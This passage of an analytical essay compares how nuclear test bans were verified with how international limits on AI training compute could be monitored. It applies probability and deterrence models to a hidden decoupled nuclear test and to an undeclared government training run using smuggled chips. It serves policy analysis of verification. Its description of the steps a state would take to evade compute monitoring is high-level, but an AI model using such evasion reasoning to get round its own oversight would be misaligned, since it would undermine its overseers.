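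Suppose an evasion plan has ten independent steps, each with a 90 per cent chance of success. The whole plan then succeeds with a probability of 0.9¹⁰, or 35 per cent. Now suppose that monitors have only a 20 per cent chance of detecting each violation, independently of the others. They would miss ten in a row with a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or 11 per cent, so they would have an 89 per cent chance of detecting at least one.

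Cryptographers use the term "covert adversary" for an opponent who will cheat only if the chance of getting caught is low enough. Such a government should hold back when

p × C > G,

where p is the chance of getting caught, C is the cost of getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. If p is 20 per cent, the penalty has to be worth more than five times the gain. This version assumes that the cheat keeps the gain even after exposure. If exposure also wipes out the gain, a penalty of more than four times the gain is enough.

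These results depend heavily on their assumptions, as the table shows.

| Starting case | Result | Changed assumption | New result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten steps, each 90% likely to succeed | 35% chance of success | An even chance that the evader is skilled (99% per step) or clumsy (81%) | 51% |
| Same | 35% | All ten steps succeed or fail together | 90% |
| Ten violations, each with a 20% chance of detection | 89% chance of detection | An even chance that the site is invisible to monitors (0%) or fairly visible (40%) | 50% |
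| Same | 89% | One violation is enough | 20% |
| 20% chance of detection, penalty ten times the gain | Cheating deterred | Penalty twice the gain | Cheating not deterred |

In the first and third rows, the average for each step or violation is unchanged, but the results shift because the steps or violations now have a common cause. A skilled team tends to do everything well, so multiplying the probabilities as if the steps were independent underestimates its chance of success. A site in a blind spot stays there for every test, so repeated tests help monitors less than one would expect from the 89 per cent figure. The wrong correction for the Soviet test site had a similar effect on yield estimates.

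The 35 per cent figure is also easy to abuse. Anyone who wants a scenario to look hopeless can split each step in two and give each half a 0.9 chance of success. The calculation also assumes that any failure ends the attempt, although a tester who finds cracks in a cavity before the explosion can abandon it and dig another.

For deterrence, the chance of getting caught, p, has to include every step from signal to punishment. If monitors have an even chance of noticing a violation, an even chance of proving it and an even chance of persuading governments to act, p is only 12.5 per cent, and the penalty has to be more than eight times the gain to deter a violation. Woolf recalls that many analysts in the 1970s and 1980s expected the United States to do nothing even if it detected Soviet cheating, an objection that no one could have answered with better sensors.

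An evader's own estimate of the chance of exposure also matters. The Congressional Research Service describes a dispute over this between supporters and opponents of the CTBT. Supporters argued that an evader would not know how sensitive American sensors were, and so would have to allow a wide margin of safety. Opponents replied that treaty members receive data from the monitoring system, so a country could set off a large mining explosion and see how well it registered. They added that the United States might keep its best evidence secret to avoid revealing what its sensors could do.

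The Office of Technology Assessment compared a treaty to an agreement that two countries will stay on their own sides of a frozen river. Whether one of them crosses depends on the thickness of the ice, the depth of the water and the value of what is on the far bank. If the water is deep and the far bank is bare, people will stay at home even when the ice is fairly thick. A country that overestimates how much its rival wants to cross may demand more monitoring than it needs.

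### One decoupled test

A 1 kt test in a deep salt cavity would be at the lower end of the yields that were actually in dispute in 1999. There is good evidence for the muffling itself. The Sterling nuclear explosion had a decoupling factor of about 70, and 1 kt is less than three times Sterling's yield, so the extrapolation is modest. The 70 kt test that Senator Lott described would be more than 180 times Sterling's yield.

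The evidence is much weaker for the rest of the plan. An earlier nuclear explosion had made Sterling's cavity, and nobody was trying to keep the work secret. The National Academies' seismologists listed nine requirements for a hidden test. If, for illustration, a tester had an independent 90 per cent chance of meeting each one, the chance of meeting all nine would be 39 per cent. But the requirements are not independent. A device that yields too much, for example, makes a stronger signal and is more likely to crack the cavity and leak gas. Because such failures tend to occur together, the chance of avoiding all of them is higher than 39 per cent if the 90 per cent figure is right for each requirement.

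The monitors' capabilities provide a second estimate. Good regional stations would have roughly an even chance of detecting the seismic signal, and the National Academies thought stations might detect escaping xenon after at least half of tests of about this size. If the two kinds of detection were independent, the tester would escape both at most about a quarter of the time. Salt seals in gas better than most rock, which helps the tester, and a station can record a signal that nobody recognises as a nuclear test. But the estimate leaves out satellites and informants, which would make escape less likely.

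Russia or China would gain only modestly from a hidden test, and a newcomer that might value a single test more would have more trouble getting the cavity right. Without the treaty, any of them could legally test at far higher yields. The scenario is therefore a good reason to put seismic stations near thick salt deposits and to assume a decoupling factor of 70 there when planning a network. It would justify rejecting a ban only for someone who already thinks the United States would lose a great deal by giving up its own tests, and that person's argument rests mostly on that loss.

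### One undeclared training run

An undeclared site with 10,000 H100-equivalents could perform 10²⁶ operations in about ten months. The evidence for this scenario has different gaps from the evidence for cavity decoupling. There is little doubt that the computing would work, because companies already train models on this scale in the open, but nobody has publicly tried to hide such a run from monitors who were looking for it.

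The evidence is strongest for getting the chips, since Epoch AI's estimate of the number smuggled into China is 66 times what this site would need. The evader would also have to power and cool the site unnoticed, replace faulty parts, supply good algorithms and data, and keep the staff quiet. If these five steps were independent and each had a 90 per cent chance of success, the plan would succeed 59 per cent of the time. The figure for the cavity is 39 per cent, but the gap exists only because this list is shorter, and somebody else might divide the same work into nine steps.

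Time matters more in hiding a training run than in hiding a nuclear test. Digging a cavity takes time, but the explosion is over in a moment, whereas a training run has to stay hidden until it ends. If monitors had an independent 5 per cent chance of finding the training site each month, they would have a 40 per cent chance of finding it within ten months. That chance would be 10 per cent if the monthly rate were 1 per cent, and 65 per cent if it were 10 per cent. There are no data for choosing among these rates.

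Monitors who found the site in the sixth month could still stop the run, but by the eleventh the evader might already have copied the finished model elsewhere. Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, writes that a system which detects a run this late "provides information, not a warning". The evader would keep the gain after exposure, so the penalty would have to be larger to deter the attempt.

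The evader could gain considerably. According to Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, some of the Claude models that advanced the frontier in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. But the evader would have to use the model to benefit from it, and using it widely might expose the evasion. Without an agreement, the same government could train openly on every chip it owned.

This scenario deserves more weight than the 1 kt test because it needs no engineering as unfamiliar as an empty salt cavity, and the model it produces could be useful immediately. Governments should therefore count existing chips before relying on a limit, and set that limit assuming some chips will stay hidden. The scenario would justify rejecting a limit altogether only if a single hidden run could do irreparable damage.

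### If one run were decisive

That possibility is the best argument for extreme caution. Daley accepts that a large enough lead in AI might bring a durable and decisive advantage, for instance if a model greatly sped up work on its successors. The gain from cheating would then be so large that no believable penalty could outweigh it. An 89 per cent chance of catching at least one of ten violations would not be enough, because the cheat would need only one violation. A government that believed this might reasonably refuse an agreement with even a small chance of undetected evasion.

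Daley points out that in such a world, a country that expected to win a lasting lead would have no reason to join an agreement that gave its rivals warning, so the trouble would start before anyone discussed monitoring. His proposal is for countries that expect development to continue and doubt that a small lead would last. It would require them to declare large training runs in advance but would not cap what they could build.

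A rival could also gain a decisive lead without a treaty. Suppose a government puts the chance of this at 10 per cent under a treaty, through cheating, and at 30 per cent in an open race. The treaty is then safer, even though the rival can evade it. If the numbers were reversed, the race would be safer. Nobody knows the real numbers, but someone who mentions only the risk of cheating has left out the risk of an open race.

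Supporters of caution have a good answer to this. A treaty would slow the honest country, which would keep advancing in an open race, so a smaller hidden run might be enough to overtake it. Opponents of the CTBT had a similar fear in 1999, that American warheads would decay while other countries tested in caverns.

How serious this is depends on what the honest country gives up. If it kept a million working H100-equivalents, it could match the computation of the hidden ten-month run in about three days, though repeating the engineering work would take longer. It would also have to learn of the run before the lead became permanent. If it had dismantled its chips and dispersed its researchers, it could not catch up so quickly. A training limit that leaves countries able to resume is therefore less vulnerable to a single cheat than a complete halt, although a halt is easier to monitor at declared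 sites.

The lasting lead is also unproven. Nobody has shown that one training run can produce it, or how large the run would have to be. Daley presents it as possible but gives no probability. It would be inconsistent to demand proof that monitoring works while taking the lasting lead for granted. But a mistake about it might be impossible to reverse, which was not true of a hidden 1 kt test. That is a fair reason to give it more weight than the evidence alone would justify.

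### Testing the doubts

Daley draws on Gallagher's work to predict that the argument over cavities will be repeated over compute. He expects some objections to expose real defects, and others to come from people who want no agreement and describe every hypothetical evasion as proof that monitoring is useless. To tell them apart, he wants tests based on threat models agreed in advance, with funding disclosed, confidence intervals reported, and the work repeated by independent teams. For sensitive work, a panel with security clearances or the trust of both sides would keep the methods secret but publish its conclusions and how uncertain they are.

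An agreed threat model would have helped in 1959. It would have had to specify the rock, the size of the cavity and the tamped explosion used for comparison, so that people could not have quoted a decoupling factor of 300 as if it depended only on the cavity. Independent replication would have been harder, since every full test needed a nuclear device. Replication is easier for AI. A government could tell one team to hide 1,000 chips in its own country and another team to find them, without breaking any treaty. Repeating the exercise with different teams and sites would begin to replace guesses about monthly detection rates with data.

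The proposals have limits. Confidence intervals cover only the errors analysts know about, and they are easy to present selectively, as the dispute over Soviet yields showed. Much of the political argument is over which threat model to choose. If the model assumes an evader with 1,000 chips, critics will ask about 10,000. A panel that keeps its methods secret asks outsiders to trust it, as the Air Force did while its inflated count of Soviet earthquakes went uncorrected. Daley concedes that the approach will fail if the parties do not trust the panel, and says the approach can only make these disputes more manageable.

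His warning about intrusion is more important. Fear of spying leads a country to restrict what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents at home use the doubt to demand a higher standard, and meeting that standard requires more access, which increases the fear of spying. AI could speed up this cycle by letting monitors infer more secrets from the same records. For example, they might use logs of chip use to work out how often a laboratory runs experiments or how quickly a country could mobilise its computers.

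The CTBT's on-site inspection rules show part of the cycle. The Congressional Research Service describes them as a compromise between governments that wanted fast, intrusive inspections and governments that feared exposing military secrets. Inspectors may search up to 1,000 square kilometres for up to 130 days. However, they get only one overflight of at most 12 hours unless the host agrees to more, and the host may cover sensitive equipment. Opponents of the treaty then cited such restrictions as reasons to doubt inspections would work.

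Daley wants monitoring systems that reveal only whether a country is complying, and that let the inspected country check what they collected. He calls it conjecture whether this could work against a hostile state. Meanwhile, governments can at least ask how much extra access would improve detection. Raising the chance of detecting each violation from 20 to 40 per cent raises the chance of catching at least one of ten violations from 89 to over 99 per cent, which hardly justifies a dispute over espionage. For a single decisive violation, the same improvement doubles the chance of detection. The case for intrusive monitoring is therefore much stronger if one violation could be decisive, and anyone who asks for such monitoring should have to show why one could be.

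### Would joint experiments have settled the dispute of 1959?

Killian thought joint nuclear experiments could show whether the theory of the big hole was right. He was probably right about the physics. If Soviet scientists had measured a test like Sterling themselves, they could not have kept arguing that a cavity had no effect, and the Americans would have had to plan with a decoupling factor well below 300. Both sides might have had a reliable estimate of that factor years earlier.

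A joint experiment in 1988 suggests how much a shared measurement can achieve. Soviet scientists came to Nevada to watch the Americans measure one of their own tests with CORRTEX, a cable in a nearby hole that the shock wave crushes as it spreads. The Reagan administration had promoted CORRTEX as more accurate than seismology. According to van der Vink and Paine, it gave a yield of 155 to 163 kt, above the legal limit of 150, while Soviet seismic stations gave 140. American officials insisted that the test was legal. The result embarrassed those who had dismissed seismology, and in 1990 the Senate unanimously approved the treaty. But by then the Cold War was ending and the administration wanted ratification, so the experiment can't explain much of the Senate's support.

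In 1960 the politics were less favourable. An experiment could not have shown whether a country could dig and empty a large cavity in secret, which became the harder question once the physics was clear. It also would not have changed what Khrushchev feared inspectors would see. People can still misuse a number that both sides accept. Lott's 1999 claim about a 70 kt test, for example, started from a factor that scientists had measured.

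Technical cooperation has worked better when governments gave it time and did not expect it to produce a treaty by itself. Daley points to the Group of Scientific Experts, an international body that spent two decades developing and testing ideas later used in the CTBT's monitoring system. He thinks AI needs much shorter cycles, perhaps starting with separate national exercises.

Governments can also learn after signing. In 1988 the Office of Technology Assessment described a phased test ban that would begin with a limit of 10 kt, which monitors could already check with confidence. The treaty would set up a network designed to monitor down to 1 or 2 kt, and governments would lower the limit as they learned how well it worked. A compute treaty could start the same way, with a high limit and a monitoring system built for a lower one. Governments would have less time to learn, however, because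 they would also have to keep lowering the limit as algorithms improved.
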